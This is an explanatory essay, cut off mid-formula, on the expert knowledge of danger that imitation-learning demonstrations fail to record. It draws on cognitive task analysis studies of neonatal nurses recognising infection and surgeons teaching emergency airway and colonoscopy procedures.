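# What expert knowledge about danger is missing from demonstration data

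## What experts know about danger and what a demonstration records

Skilled people avoid harm partly by noticing early signs of trouble and ruling out risky options before trying them. Engineers who train artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do skilled work often start from demonstration data, which records the situations an expert met and the actions the expert took. For about forty years, psychologists who study experts have developed methods, known as cognitive task analysis, for finding the expertise that such a record leaves out.

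A driver on a residential street approaches a delivery van parked at the kerb, slows from 30 miles an hour to 20, passes the van, meets nobody and speeds up again. If the car is fitted with sensors, the recording contains its speed at each instant, the pedal and steering positions, the distance to the van and the video from the front camera. It does not contain the driver's thought that a child could step out from behind the van, the plan for that event, or the alternative the driver rejected, such as swinging wide into the oncoming lane without slowing down. The recording also does not show whether the driver slowed because of the van, since a driver who slowed to read a house number could have produced the same data.

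Some of what mattered may be in the recording but not labeled. The video may well show the gap under the van where feet would appear, but nothing marks that gap as more important than the hedge or the sky. The plan and the rejected alternative do not appear in the video at all.

### Demonstrations and imitation

Write *s* for a state, meaning whatever the recording holds about the situation at one moment, and *a* for the action the expert took at that moment. A demonstration is then a sequence of pairs:

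(s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), …, (s_T, a_T)

A policy is the rule by which a trained system chooses an action in each situation. Many policies work with probabilities, so π(a | s) stands for the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in state *s*. Imitation learning means training a policy to act as the demonstrator did. In its simplest form, engineers pool all *M* recorded pairs and adjust the policy to make one quantity as small as possible:

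L(π) = −(1/M) Σ log π(a | s), summed over the recorded pairs

Each term is close to zero when the policy gives the recorded action a probability close to one, and it grows as that probability falls.

A safety constraint is a condition that must hold whatever the task, such as never hitting a pedestrian. L has no term for such constraints. If the expert always kept to the constraint, a policy that closely matches the expert will usually keep to it too in similar states. That is useful, but the recording of the van fits many rules besides the one the driver followed, including "slow down where something could hide a child", "slow down beside vans" and "slow down on this street". At a hedge on another road, only the first of these rules requires slowing down, and L cannot distinguish between them until somebody records a drive past one.

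An interviewer could ask the driver. An elicited explanation is what an expert says, when asked, about cues, reasons, limits and rejected options. A cue is something the expert perceives that changes their judgment of the situation. How much an explanation can add depends on whether the expert can put the missing knowledge into words.

### Knowledge that goes unsaid

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, based his account of human knowledge on the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which people can pick out among thousands without being able to say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical essay on the idea, points out that the slogan is vague about what people cannot tell. It could mean that they can tell any given part of what they know but not all of it at once, or that some parts can never be put into words.

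The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge could be stated but isn't, because someone is keeping a secret or the expert doesn't realize that the learner needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Riders cannot state it, but Collins thinks that science in principle can, and Polanyi gave a formula relating the curve a rider must steer to the speed and the angle of lean. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society, and Collins holds that, as far as we can foresee, nobody will be able to spell it out. On this account, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

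A rival view emphasizes what people could say but don't. Kneebone and Woods (2014), in *Recapturing the History of Surgical Practice Through Simulation-based Re-enactment*, attribute it to the scholars Alberto Cambrosio and Peter Keating, who count as tacit some things that people leave out in everyday settings, perhaps because they seem trivial or because everyone present already knows them. Kneebone and Woods contrast this with Collins, whom they cite for the definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that is impossible to verbalize. The two views are closer than this contrast suggests, because Collins's category of relational tacit knowledge includes such unsaid things. The remaining disagreement is over how much they matter. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, observes that Collins finds relational knowledge less interesting theoretically than the collective kind, and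 argues that it deserves more attention.

The knowledge of danger that experts have merely left unsaid is probably the part to collect first, because asking can recover it. A driver of twenty years may never mention watching the gap under a parked van, because it seems too obvious. But asking in the abstract may not be enough. Kneebone and Woods brought retired surgical teams back together to re-enact a gallbladder operation of the 1980s, and filmed one team as its members handled old instruments in a museum store. The objects brought back ways of working that the surgical teams no longer consciously remembered and that an ordinary interview would have missed. Experts can therefore put some of their knowledge into words only when they have the right prompt.

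For safety training, tacit knowledge is more usefully defined broadly, as knowledge a person uses without stating it, whether or not they could state it. A trainer can leave open the philosophical question of which knowledge could be stated, because a learner who never receives the warning is equally exposed either way.

One of Collins's own studies offers some support for imitation. In the 1970s Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that no scientist succeeded from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser. Among other things, they copied a short electrical lead at the top of the device, without necessarily knowing that its length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this can hardly count as tacit knowledge if nobody knew it. The objection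 seems right, and it implies that faithful copying can carry over a safeguard that no interview would bring out, because the expert doesn't know it is one.

### How cognitive task analysis works

Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, traces the phrase "cognitive task analysis" to the late 1970s. Machines were taking over repetitive physical work, and existing task analysis, which described visible behavior, was little help in studying the thinking that people still had to do. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, similarly note that someone watching a manager can see the moment of decision and the steps that follow, but can't as easily see which cues the manager used or what past experience the manager drew on. The methods vary widely (one review that Militello cites sorted more than a hundred), but a typical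 project has five stages.

Analysts begin by reading manuals, procedures and case records, partly to avoid wasting the expert's time. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, remarks that it would have made no sense to ask an expert in reading aerial photographs what limestone is. The reading also helps analysts find what the documents leave out, so they can ask about it. One weather forecaster told Hoffman's team that she predicted when fog would lift by looking toward downtown and counting the floors she could see above the ground. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. No formal procedure would contain such a rule, and Hoffman adds that some of what practitioners know involves departing from what they are supposed to do. Analysts must also choose their experts carefully, because rank and years of service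 are imperfect guides to skill.

Next, the analysts observe the experts, where the setting allows it. They may ask the experts to think aloud as they work, or review a video with them afterwards. Skinner, Diller and colleagues (2018) describe both options, which they considered when preparing a training system for robotic surgery, in *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring*. In an emergency neither may be practical, and the analysts then rely mainly on the interview.

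The best-established interview is the critical decision method, which takes an expert back through one real, difficult incident. Gary Klein and colleagues developed it in the 1980s with fire commanders, among others. Brown and colleagues lay it out as four passes, or "sweeps", over the same event:

1. The expert picks an incident in which he or she made the decisions, and tells it from start to finish with as little interruption as possible.
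2. The interviewer tells the story back, the expert corrects it, and together they draw up a timeline with its turning points. One interviewer asked emergency responders which scenes a Hollywood film of the incident would need.
3. They go through the timeline again, and at each turning point the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what it meant, what the expert expected to happen next, and which options were open.
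4. The interviewer asks "what if?" How would a novice have acted here? What would the expert do differently now?

The method depends on the third and fourth sweeps to get beyond a narrative of actions. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, an early full account of the method, list the questions in more detail. The questions cover missing information the expert would have liked, earlier incidents that came to mind, and errors. Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that when experts recognized a situation at once and acted on it, the cues were hard to obtain because the experts had been less conscious of them. Slower decisions gave better material. This weakness matters for safety because many of the decisions of most interest are fast.

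Researchers code the interviews to make them usable. Militello describes a project at a children's hospital in Cincinnati on recognizing sepsis, a dangerous reaction of the whole body to infection. The team interviewed 14 physicians, from interns to senior faculty, and obtained accounts of 23 incidents. At least two analysts read each account, extracted the cues it mentioned and then met to agree on a list. Assessing capillary refill, the time color takes to return to pressed skin, required judgment, and physicians did it in several ways, so the analysts made a separate inventory of the signs involved. Simulator designers worked from the lists, and wrapped a mannequin's hands and feet in ice because physicians had mentioned cold limbs as a sign of poor circulation.

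The last stage is checking the findings with people who did not supply them. Experts outside the study can rate whether the cues are accurate and specific, and analysts can measure how often they agree with each other. Militello also cites work in which interviewees gave the same account of an incident three and five months later, although a consistent account can still include the wrong reason. The Cincinnati team tested performance by giving 18 physicians three simulated sepsis cases each. The physicians recognized sepsis in 19 of the 54 runs. The odds of recognition were 2.6 times higher for experts than for novices, which Militello takes as evidence that the scenarios require expert thinking. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 13.8, so the result is also compatible with no difference.

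Brown and colleagues say a core assumption of these studies is that the researcher judges only how the expert reached a choice, not whether the choice was valid. When experts agree, cognitive task analysis can therefore be documenting a mistake they share. Experts also leave out many steps when they describe their own procedures, even when they are willing to explain them.

A full critical decision interview can take two hours and needs a practiced interviewer. In 1998 Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published a shorter toolkit for course designers, *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)*, which grew out of work for the US Navy. It has three interviews:

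- In the task diagram, the expert breaks the job into three to six steps and marks those that need judgment.
- In the knowledge audit, the interviewer goes through known features of expertise, such as noticing what others miss or distrusting faulty equipment, and asks for a real example of each.
- In the simulation interview, the expert works through a ready-made scenario and then answers questions about each major event in it.

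A summary table then lists the difficult judgments, why they are difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies experts use. The fuller project report, *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997), includes a sample from search and rescue in a burning building. Searchers stop and hold their breath so that the noise of their air supply doesn't cover the sound of a victim breathing, but a film of the search would show them standing still.

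To test the toolkit, the developers gave 23 psychology graduate students a six-hour workshop and sent them to interview firefighters and naval electronic warfare technicians. Raters found that the material the students collected was relevant and accurate, and that most of it was about thinking. Militello and colleagues acknowledge that because the method is fast, its short examples often lack the detail and the sense of unfolding events that a full incident account has. Some Navy instructors were skeptical of the project. They thought that sailors learn such skills aboard ship, and feared that writing them down would produce one more list of procedures.

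### Three ways that knowledge of danger goes missing

Demonstration data can omit an expert's knowledge of danger when a cue changes the expert's judgment but not their action, when the expert rejects an option, or when the dangerous situation never arises.

Suppose the driver has already slowed to 20 beside the van and now sees a ball lying by its rear wheel. The driver expects a child, gets ready to brake, and carries on at 20. The driver would have carried on at 20 without the ball too, so the recorded action is the same in both states, and a policy that ignores balls reaches exactly the same value of L on these pairs as one that takes account of them. Klein and MacGregor distinguish new information that overturns a commander's picture of the situation, leading the commander to drop one goal for another, from new information that only fills the picture in. A change of goal will often show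 up in what the commander does next, but a fuller picture may not be visible in the commander's actions until something else happens. The questions about cues in the third sweep are meant to uncover both kinds of information. In a study of paramedics, they produced a list of the signs by which crews recognized heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appeared.

Yuan (2026) makes a similar claim about AI systems in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*: experts act on weak signals that task logs and performance measures often fail to capture. The paper sets out a vision and includes no measurements, so it makes the gap plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

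A demonstration records even less about the options an expert rejected. A driver who considered swerving into the oncoming lane and dismissed the idea leaves the same record as a driver who never thought of it. For each recorded action, L depends only on the probability the policy gives to that action. Suppose one policy gives probability 0.90 to slowing down, 0.09 to holding speed and 0.01 to swerving, while a second gives 0.90 to slowing down, 0.01 to holding speed and 0.09 to swerving. If the recorded action is slowing down, both policies score −log 0.90, about 0.105, although the second swerves nine times as often. Training on other recordings may happen to make swerving less likely, and some training objectives penalize an action by its distance from the recorded one. But that distance is a poor measure of danger, because braking slightly later than the expert can be worse than braking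 much harder.

Interviewers look for this knowledge at what Klein and MacGregor call decision points, moments when a different course was possible. They ask which alternatives the expert considered, which ones a less experienced person might have chosen, and what the reasons were against each. They ask about the less experienced person because an expert may no longer notice that a bad option is available.

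In the remaining case, the record contains no relevant state. One cause is that such states are rare. Klein and MacGregor argue that expertise often appears only at the edges of a field, in problems that most trained people seldom or never meet. Ordinary recordings will contain few of these problems, but more recording helps. An event that occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving should appear about a hundred times in a million hours.

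The other cause is prevention, and recording the same expert for longer helps much less with it. Experts can "head off problems before they develop", as Militello and colleagues put it, and the more reliably they do so, the fewer of those problems appear in the data. A driver who slows beside every van will seldom be a few feet from a child at 30 miles an hour, so the recordings will contain few examples of what to do there or of how close is too close.

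To learn about situations missing from the record, interviewers can choose incidents in which prevention nearly failed, or ask about events that did not happen. The knowledge audit has a related question about anomalies, which covers noticing when something that should happen doesn't. Commoncog's *An Easier Method for Extracting Tacit Knowledge* gives the question in full. In a study of wildland firefighters, Klein and MacGregor found it especially useful to ask what might have happened if the firefighter had not taken a given action, because the answers brought out the expectation behind it. These answers are still forecasts, and a recording of the day can't be used to check them because the fire they describe never happened.

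## Neonatal nurses and the first signs of infection

Nurses in neonatal intensive care units, which treat premature and seriously ill newborns, often become suspicious because of a small change in a baby. At first, the nurse may only watch that baby more closely, much as a driver who sees a ball beside a parked van may get ready to brake without changing speed.

One disease neonatal nurses watch for is necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that kills part of the bowel and often perforates it. In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) reports that 20 to 40 percent of cases are fatal and that early detection is critical to survival. But the early signs are easily mistaken for those of an underdeveloped digestive system, and most babies in the unit will probably show some of them at some point.

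### Nineteen nurses and 117 changes of mind

Militello's team interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and five less experienced ones from three hospitals. The highly experienced nurses had worked in neonatal intensive care for ten years on average, and their managers had nominated them as experts in assessing patients. The other five had one to three years of experience there. In critical decision interviews of up to two hours, each nurse described an incident in which they had correctly suspected the disease. The interviewers then asked for a case in which the nurse had suspected it wrongly, and for one in which the nurse had missed the early signs or attributed them to another problem.

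The analysts divided each account wherever the nurse's assessment of the baby changed. They called the pieces "situation assessment shifts" and counted 117, an average of 3.8 per incident, which implies about 31 incidents. For each shift they coded the cues the nurse noticed or looked for, the nurse's level of concern, whether the nurse suspected the disease, and what the nurse did.

Two people independently coded a random sample of 24 shifts. Militello reports their agreement as kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

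κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa was 0.81 for cues, 0.82 for concern, 0.74 for suspicion and 0.50 for actions. So the coders agreed more about what a nurse had noticed and how worried the nurse was than about what the nurse had done. Militello doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the coders drew the line between watching and acting in different places, because a nurse who feels the baby's abdomen again and reads back through the chart is doing both. But the sample is small, and kappa also depends on how common each code is. One coder then coded the remaining 93 shifts alone.

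### From closer watching to a call

Militello sorted the signs that nurses mentioned into three groups:

- Early gastrointestinal signs include a growing girth, milk left in the stomach from the last feed, vomiting and hidden blood in the stool.
- Signs of infection include a change in color or activity, more pauses in breathing or slowings of the heart, an unstable temperature and "look of the baby".
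- Late gastrointestinal signs include a hard or discolored abdomen, an absence of bowel sounds, visible blood in the stool, and a dramatic change in any of the early signs.

The interviews yielded three rules. When one or two early signs appear, an experienced nurse begins to suspect the disease. The nurse is still only slightly concerned but starts looking for more bowel trouble and for signs of infection. When two or more early signs occur together with signs of infection, the nurse usually notifies a doctor or the charge nurse, so that staff can stop feeds and a doctor can examine the baby. When any late sign appears, the nurse calls a doctor immediately.

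Suppose a hospital logged what each nurse did and when. Under the first rule, the log would show ordinary feeds and care. It might include an extra girth measurement if the nurse wrote one down, but not the extra glances into the incubator or what the nurse was looking for. If the signs then faded, the log would look like that of an uneventful night. Under the second rule, the log would show a call, a halt to feeds and an examination, and a reader would date the nurse's concern from the call, although it had begun earlier. Under the third, it would show an urgent call. A policy trained on such logs and the baby's chart could probably learn the third rule, because a conspicuous sign leads directly to an action, but by the time that sign appears the baby already needs immediate attention.

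The chart adds less to the first stage than one might expect. Girth, leftover milk and stool tests can all be in it, and would then belong to the recorded state *s*. But nurses mentioned these signs at every level of concern, from level 1, the lowest, to level 4:

| Sign | Level 1 (28 shifts) | Level 2 (20 shifts) | Level 3 (43 shifts) | Level 4 (26 shifts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing girth | 29% | 45% | 44% | 19% |
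| Milk left in stomach | 25% | 50% | 28% | 23% |
| Hidden blood in stool | 11% | 40% | 19% | 12% |

None of the three was much more common at the highest level than at the lowest, so knowing that a baby's girth has grown does not separate a slightly wary nurse from an alarmed one. (The percentages count what nurses brought up in interviews. A nurse describing a baby with a hard abdomen may simply not have bothered to mention girth.)

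Hospitals can put some of this watching on record. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *N/IICU Clinical Pathway for Evaluation and Treatment* sorts babies into zones by how strongly staff suspect infection. In the yellow zone, for suspected infection without shock, the nurse and the clinician who writes the orders reassess the baby every 30 to 60 minutes. A log kept under this protocol would record the reassessments but not what the staff were looking for. The green zone, for low suspicion, has no such interval, though a nurse's first doubts would usually fall there.

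### Why one sign means little

Nearly all of these signs have an innocent explanation when they occur alone, but a combination can be much stronger evidence of disease. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of every 1,000 babies in a unit develop the disease, and that a certain sign appears in half of those babies and a fifth of the others. The sign will then appear in 20 babies with the disease and 192 without it, so only about 9 percent of the babies with the sign have the disease. If there are three such signs, each independent of the others, all three will appear in about 5 babies with the disease and 8 without it, so about 39 percent of the babies with all three signs have the disease.

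Real signs are not independent, which helps explain the second rule. An immature gut can cause both a swollen abdomen and leftover milk, so leftover milk adds little evidence when the abdomen is already swollen. An immature gut is a less obvious explanation if the baby also turns pale and has more frequent pauses in breathing. After an early bowel sign, a sign of infection therefore adds more evidence than another bowel sign would.

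The baby's own history matters as much. Militello found that when a reading was out of range, experienced nurses searched the chart for something that would explain it in that baby. *Using a Sociotechnical Model to Understand Challenges with Sepsis Recognition* (2022) reports interviews with 31 clinicians at a children's hospital that was preparing to introduce a machine-learning system for recognizing sepsis. All of them mentioned how much vital signs vary from baby to baby. Most babies in the unit have readings outside the normal range, so standard thresholds work poorly, and staff have to learn what is usual for each baby, including how alert it normally is. If *s* holds only the current readings, a policy cannot represent a departure from that baseline. A longer history would help, but only with changes that someone recorded, and the clinicians said that record-keeping varied.

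The same interviews show that a nurse's knowledge can also go missing when it isn't passed on. Colleagues generally trusted an experienced nurse's "gut feeling" that something was wrong. Yet in many of the cases where staff had recognized sepsis late, information had not passed up the chain from nurse to senior physician. Some staff had been reluctant to raise a vague concern, or to go over a colleague's head when nobody responded. In such a case, the log shows no call even though the nurse had already judged correctly.

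### Signs that were not in the textbooks

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the critical decision method to ask expert neonatal nurses how they recognized early sepsis. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer, 2019) reports that 36 percent of the cues the nurses used to diagnose it correctly were absent from the medical literature and training materials. These included "sick eyes", poor muscle tone and edema (swelling caused by fluid). Educators later added the new cues to textbooks and training materials.

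The figure counts cues without weighing them, so we can't tell from it how many diagnoses depended on the unpublished ones. It also measures a gap in the literature, not in demonstration data. Edema might be in a baby's chart while missing from every textbook, and girth might be in textbooks but missing from the chart. The nursing texts Militello consulted included the common signs of necrotizing enterocolitis, but usually in a list that didn't separate early signs from late ones and had little about the rest of the baby. Much of what her interviews added was the order in which signs appear and the way they combine.

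Some of the new cues are also only partly explained. A nurse who has never seen "sick eyes" would know from the term where to look, but would still need examples to recognize them, as would anyone labeling images for an AI system.

### Experience, hindsight and outcomes

Militello was surprised to find few differences in how the two groups of nurses assessed the disease. She suggests that the second group was too experienced. All five had worked as nurses for at least two years, which may be long enough to learn these strategies. Because the group had only five people, the study could also have missed a sizeable difference.

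Other studies have found differences between experience levels. *From beginner to expert* (1992), based on interviews with critical care nurses and observation of some of them, describes four levels of practice at which nurses notice and respond to different things. *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training* (Patterson, Militello and colleagues, 2016) compared physicians' accounts of sepsis cases and found that experts described more hypothesis testing and more violated expectations than novices. The novices in that study were interns, with much less experience than Militello's second group. If two years on a ward are enough, the knowledge is less rare than the word "expert" suggests. It would still be missing from the log, because quietly watching a baby more closely leaves no record, however experienced the nurse is.

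Hindsight is a more serious problem for the list of cues. The nurses knew how each case had ended when they described it, and signs that fit the ending are easier to remember. Asking about mistaken suspicions helps, but none of the questions covered babies who showed the same signs but worried nobody and stayed well. Without those cases, the interviews cannot show how often a sign is a false alarm.

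Finding that out requires comparing signs with outcomes, which researchers have done for only some of the cues. In *Clinician observation of physiological trend monitoring to identify late-onset sepsis*, clinicians looked at graphs of babies' vital signs and judged whether each baby had developed sepsis. The median clinician was right about 67 percent of the recordings, and about 82 percent when very confident. Overall, they identified 53 percent of the babies with sepsis and 80 percent of those without it, and advanced neonatal nurse practitioners did best. The graphs evidently contain useful information that experience helps people to read, but clinicians relying on them alone would miss nearly half the infected babies. The study didn't test color, muscle tone or "sick eyes", since the clinicians saw only graphs. Researchers have separately built monitors that detect reduced heart rate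 variability and brief slowings of the heart, which may precede a diagnosis of sepsis. These changes resemble one of the infection signs on Militello's list.

Hospital records allow a broader comparison. *Sepsis Huddles in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (Coggins, Carr and colleagues, 2024) compares the signs that staff documented as reasons for a sepsis evaluation with the infections that babies turned out to have. The study covers only babies for whom staff had held a "sepsis huddle", so it would not include a sign that led a nurse to watch for an hour and then relax.

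Official guidance now recognizes judgments of this kind. NICE's *Risk factors and clinical indicators* (2021), part of the British guideline on infection in newborns, lists "Appears ill to a healthcare professional" among the indicators of possible late-onset infection, along with a parent's concern about a change in the baby's behavior. This gives staff a recognized reason to speak up. However, the entry doesn't describe what an ill baby looks like, and its inclusion doesn't show how well the sign predicts infection.

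### Turning the interviews into training

The team turned the physicians' accounts of sepsis into a training course at Cincinnati Children's Hospital. They wrote six simulated cases, five of sepsis and one of an abnormal heart rhythm that is easy to mistake for it. One of the sepsis cases looked at first like simple fluid loss. Militello (2026) explains that simulations had typically started with a patient who was already acutely ill, but several physicians had described slow declines with subtle signs that were easy to miss. The designers therefore started their cases earlier in the illness. They also showed trainees pictures and videos of skin without interpreting them, and instructors used a voice modulator to speak through the mannequin as a baby, a toddler or an older child, so that trainees had to judge the patient's mental state for themselves.

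The test runs of these cases are also a small test of how well actions reveal recognition. In *A validation argument for a simulation based training course*, Geis and colleagues (2018) measured recognition with a tool that assesses a person's understanding of a situation, and scored the physicians' treatment separately with checklists and overall performance ratings. For each additional point on the overall rating for early sepsis management, the odds that the physician had recognized sepsis were 4.1 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 10.0). For each additional point on the checklist, the odds were 1.8 times as high, but the interval (0.9 to 3.6) is compatible with no association. Scores for general pediatric life support followed the same pattern. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared directly because a point on one scale is not equivalent to a point on the other.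 Still, the checklist scores, which are the closest thing here to a log of actions, were not clearly associated with recognizing the disease.

Those runs tested the simulated cases before the hospital added them to its program for resident physicians, so they did not measure whether the training works. The evidence that it works is mostly informal. By late 2022 the hospital was running the sepsis cases in 45 two-hour sessions a year, and faculty reported that residents had become better at recognizing sepsis. A series of sepsis cases was then missed in units that residents did not cover and that had not received the training. Militello treats this as a natural experiment but acknowledges that nobody can know for certain. The units also differed in their patients and staff, and she gives no rate of missed cases for either group. This evidence does not establish her summary claim that the training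 improved patient outcomes.

Pooled studies of training based on expert interviews have found large gains in learning, but better learning does not necessarily reduce patient deaths. AHRQ, the US healthcare research agency that funded the Cincinnati project, reviewed a wider range of practices for predicting and recognizing sepsis. It found no good evidence that these practices reduce deaths or shorten hospital stays among adults, though they may improve the process of care for newborns in intensive care.

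## Surgeons teaching an emergency airway procedure

Surgical educators have filmed experts as they teach and checked their words against a reference list of steps to measure how much an expert leaves out of an ordinary explanation. The interviews with neonatal nurses brought out signs that textbooks lacked, but did not measure these omissions.

One of the procedures they studied is cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the front of the neck. Doctors resort to it when a patient cannot breathe and they cannot get a tube in through the mouth or nose. The operator cuts the skin, finds by touch a small membrane just below the Adam's apple, cuts across it and inserts a tube. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching the procedure. They then interviewed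 each expert, who first described the procedure freely and afterwards answered prompts. Interviews with three more surgeons helped the researchers to draw up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps, against which they compared the lessons:

| Type of step | Number on the list | Average number left out of the lesson | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
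| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The teachers explained how to perform only 13 percent of the actions. In the interviews, they described an average of 20 of the 46 steps (44 percent) before prompting and 31 (66 percent) with prompting. Zehnder and colleagues report this gain as 22 percent more steps, but it is 22 percentage points, or about 50 percent more steps. The study had no comparison group of surgeons who got a second try without prompts, so some of the gain may come from having more time to think.

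### What a film keeps and a lesson loses

These percentages measure what the teachers did not say, and a surgeon can carry out a step without mentioning it. *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) includes a checklist for the same procedure, based on interviews with six trauma surgeons. The steps include steadying the windpipe with the non-dominant hand, making a vertical cut 1.5 to 2.5 centimeters long and spreading the opening by 5 to 10 millimeters. A film of a surgeon demonstrating the procedure would show all of this even if the surgeon never mentioned it, although a viewer would have to estimate the lengths.

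The film would not show the first item on the checklist, which is having the correct reasons for performing the procedure. Filming usually starts after the surgeon has decided to operate, and patients whom the surgeon decided not to cut never appear. A system trained only on transcripts of the three lessons would miss about half of the actions. Film could supply many of them, but a system trained only on film would have to guess at most of the decisions.

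An earlier study of colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera, makes it easier to distinguish what surgeons say from what they do. A surgeon has to steer the camera past a bend in the bowel whether or not they mention it. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three expert surgeons examining patients while junior residents watched. The surgeons had been told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, but they mentioned only 61, 46 and 50 percent of the 26 steps on the checklist, and explained how to perform 50, 30 and 26 percent of the steps. They stated 43, 25 and 38 percent of the decision points.

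One of those decision points was how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. Ordinary video does not record force. A force sensor would, but readings from a surgeon who always stayed within the limit would not show how much force causes harm. The interviews only partly filled this gap, because the checklist entry lists the judgment but does not specify a limit.

### The claim that experts leave out 70 percent

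In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) found that surgeons who described a procedure unaided omitted nearly 70 percent of the necessary decision steps. A course description by Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, also applies the figure to decisions. Writers on expertise sometimes say more broadly that experts leave out 70 percent of what they know. For example, Morozova, Martindale and Currie (2017), in *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation*, cite the 2012 paper but write that surgeons recalling a procedure omitted almost 70 percent of the information that novices need.

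The cricothyrotomy teachers left out about 28 of 46 steps of all types, or 60 percent. The list of steps came from interviews, so it lacks any step that no surgeon mentioned, and the percentage is therefore not a share of everything the teachers knew. Some of the steps counted as omissions may also be ones that a surgeon performs differently or considers unnecessary.

The samples are tiny. With three teachers and five decisions, 73 percent is about 11 omissions out of 15 opportunities. One more remark from one surgeon would have lowered it to 67 percent.

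Clark and colleagues studied a larger group, asking ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury, into the main artery of the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, five had visual aids and surgical instruments, and one, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview. The interview produced an account about 70 percent more complete and accurate than the others. But because only one surgeon was interviewed this way, the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that surgeon's skill at explaining. They also found that heavy use of the instruments made surgeons' descriptions more complete, which fits what Kneebone and Woods saw when retired surgical teams handled their old tools.

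Richard Clark and Maura Sullivan worked on all three of these omission studies, so the results are not independent. Together, the studies make it likely that experts leave out much of a procedure, including many of its decisions, when they explain it unaided, but they are too small to establish what percentage is left out.

### Is automation the cause?

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to the automation of skill. In their account, a learner starts with declarative knowledge, or facts that a person can state. With practice this becomes procedural knowledge, the ability to do the task. Over the years the steps blend together and run quickly with little conscious attention, until the expert can no longer recall them. If that is right, carelessness does not explain why surgeons skip steps in a lesson, and asking them to be more thorough will not bring the steps back.

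The colonoscopy study tried to rule out the simpler explanation that teachers leave things out to avoid overloading beginners. After the lesson, the researchers asked the surgeons to describe the procedure again and add anything they had missed. All three had a reputation as outstanding teachers, but they still left things out.

In the cricothyrotomy interviews, prompting led surgeons to describe about 11 more steps each on average, which suggests they had not completely lost access to that knowledge. They seem to have forgotten the steps in the ordinary way and remembered them when asked the right question. Someone who thinks the knowledge had become automatic could reply that the surgeons were inferring the steps rather than remembering them. Interviews with fire commanders have a similar problem, because the reasons experts recall may be inaccurate.

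The teachers omitted 71 percent of the clinical knowledge and 51 percent of the actions. This is the reverse of what we would expect from automation, which should affect well-practiced actions most and stated facts least. Perhaps the teachers assumed that their students already knew the facts.

Automation also takes practice, so we would expect experts to omit more from procedures they perform often. Campbell and colleagues note that even expert surgeons do not perform cricothyrotomy very often, whereas colonoscopy is routine for a colorectal surgeon. Yet the cricothyrotomy teachers left out 73 percent of the decisions, compared with an average of about 65 percent for the colonoscopy teachers. They also did not explain how to perform 87 percent of the actions, compared with about 65 percent of the steps in colonoscopy. This comparison rests on six surgeons and two lists built differently,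 and surgeons may have learned to cut and handle tubes automatically through other operations. Still, the teachers omitted more from the less common procedure, which is the opposite of what we would expect from automation.

Filming recently trained residents giving the same lesson would directly test whether automation causes the omissions. If it does, residents should leave out a smaller share of what they know than experts do. If they leave out the same share, the difficulty lies in explaining a procedure aloud, regardless of experience. None of the three studies included such a group.

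Surgeons probably left out some steps because the case didn't call for them. A surgeon who finds no polyps has little reason to explain how to choose between a hot and a cold snare, the wire loops used to remove them. Sullivan and colleagues accept that the surgeons might have said more during a harder case or with a patient who had unusual anatomy.

The four transplant surgeons whom Morozova and colleagues interviewed sometimes struggled to recall a specific incident. They explained that cases in which their expertise had prevented a complication had not registered in memory. A surgeon may be able to describe the skill, unlike one that has become automatic, but not remember the occasion. An interview built around memorable incidents will tend to miss such cases. Morozova and colleagues suggest that a simulated case, which they had no time to use, might have helped.

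### How many experts to interview

Even with prompting, the average cricothyrotomy expert described only two-thirds of the list, so one interview is not enough. A simple model shows how the number needed depends on how common the knowledge is. If each expert mentions a given item with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* experts mentions it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

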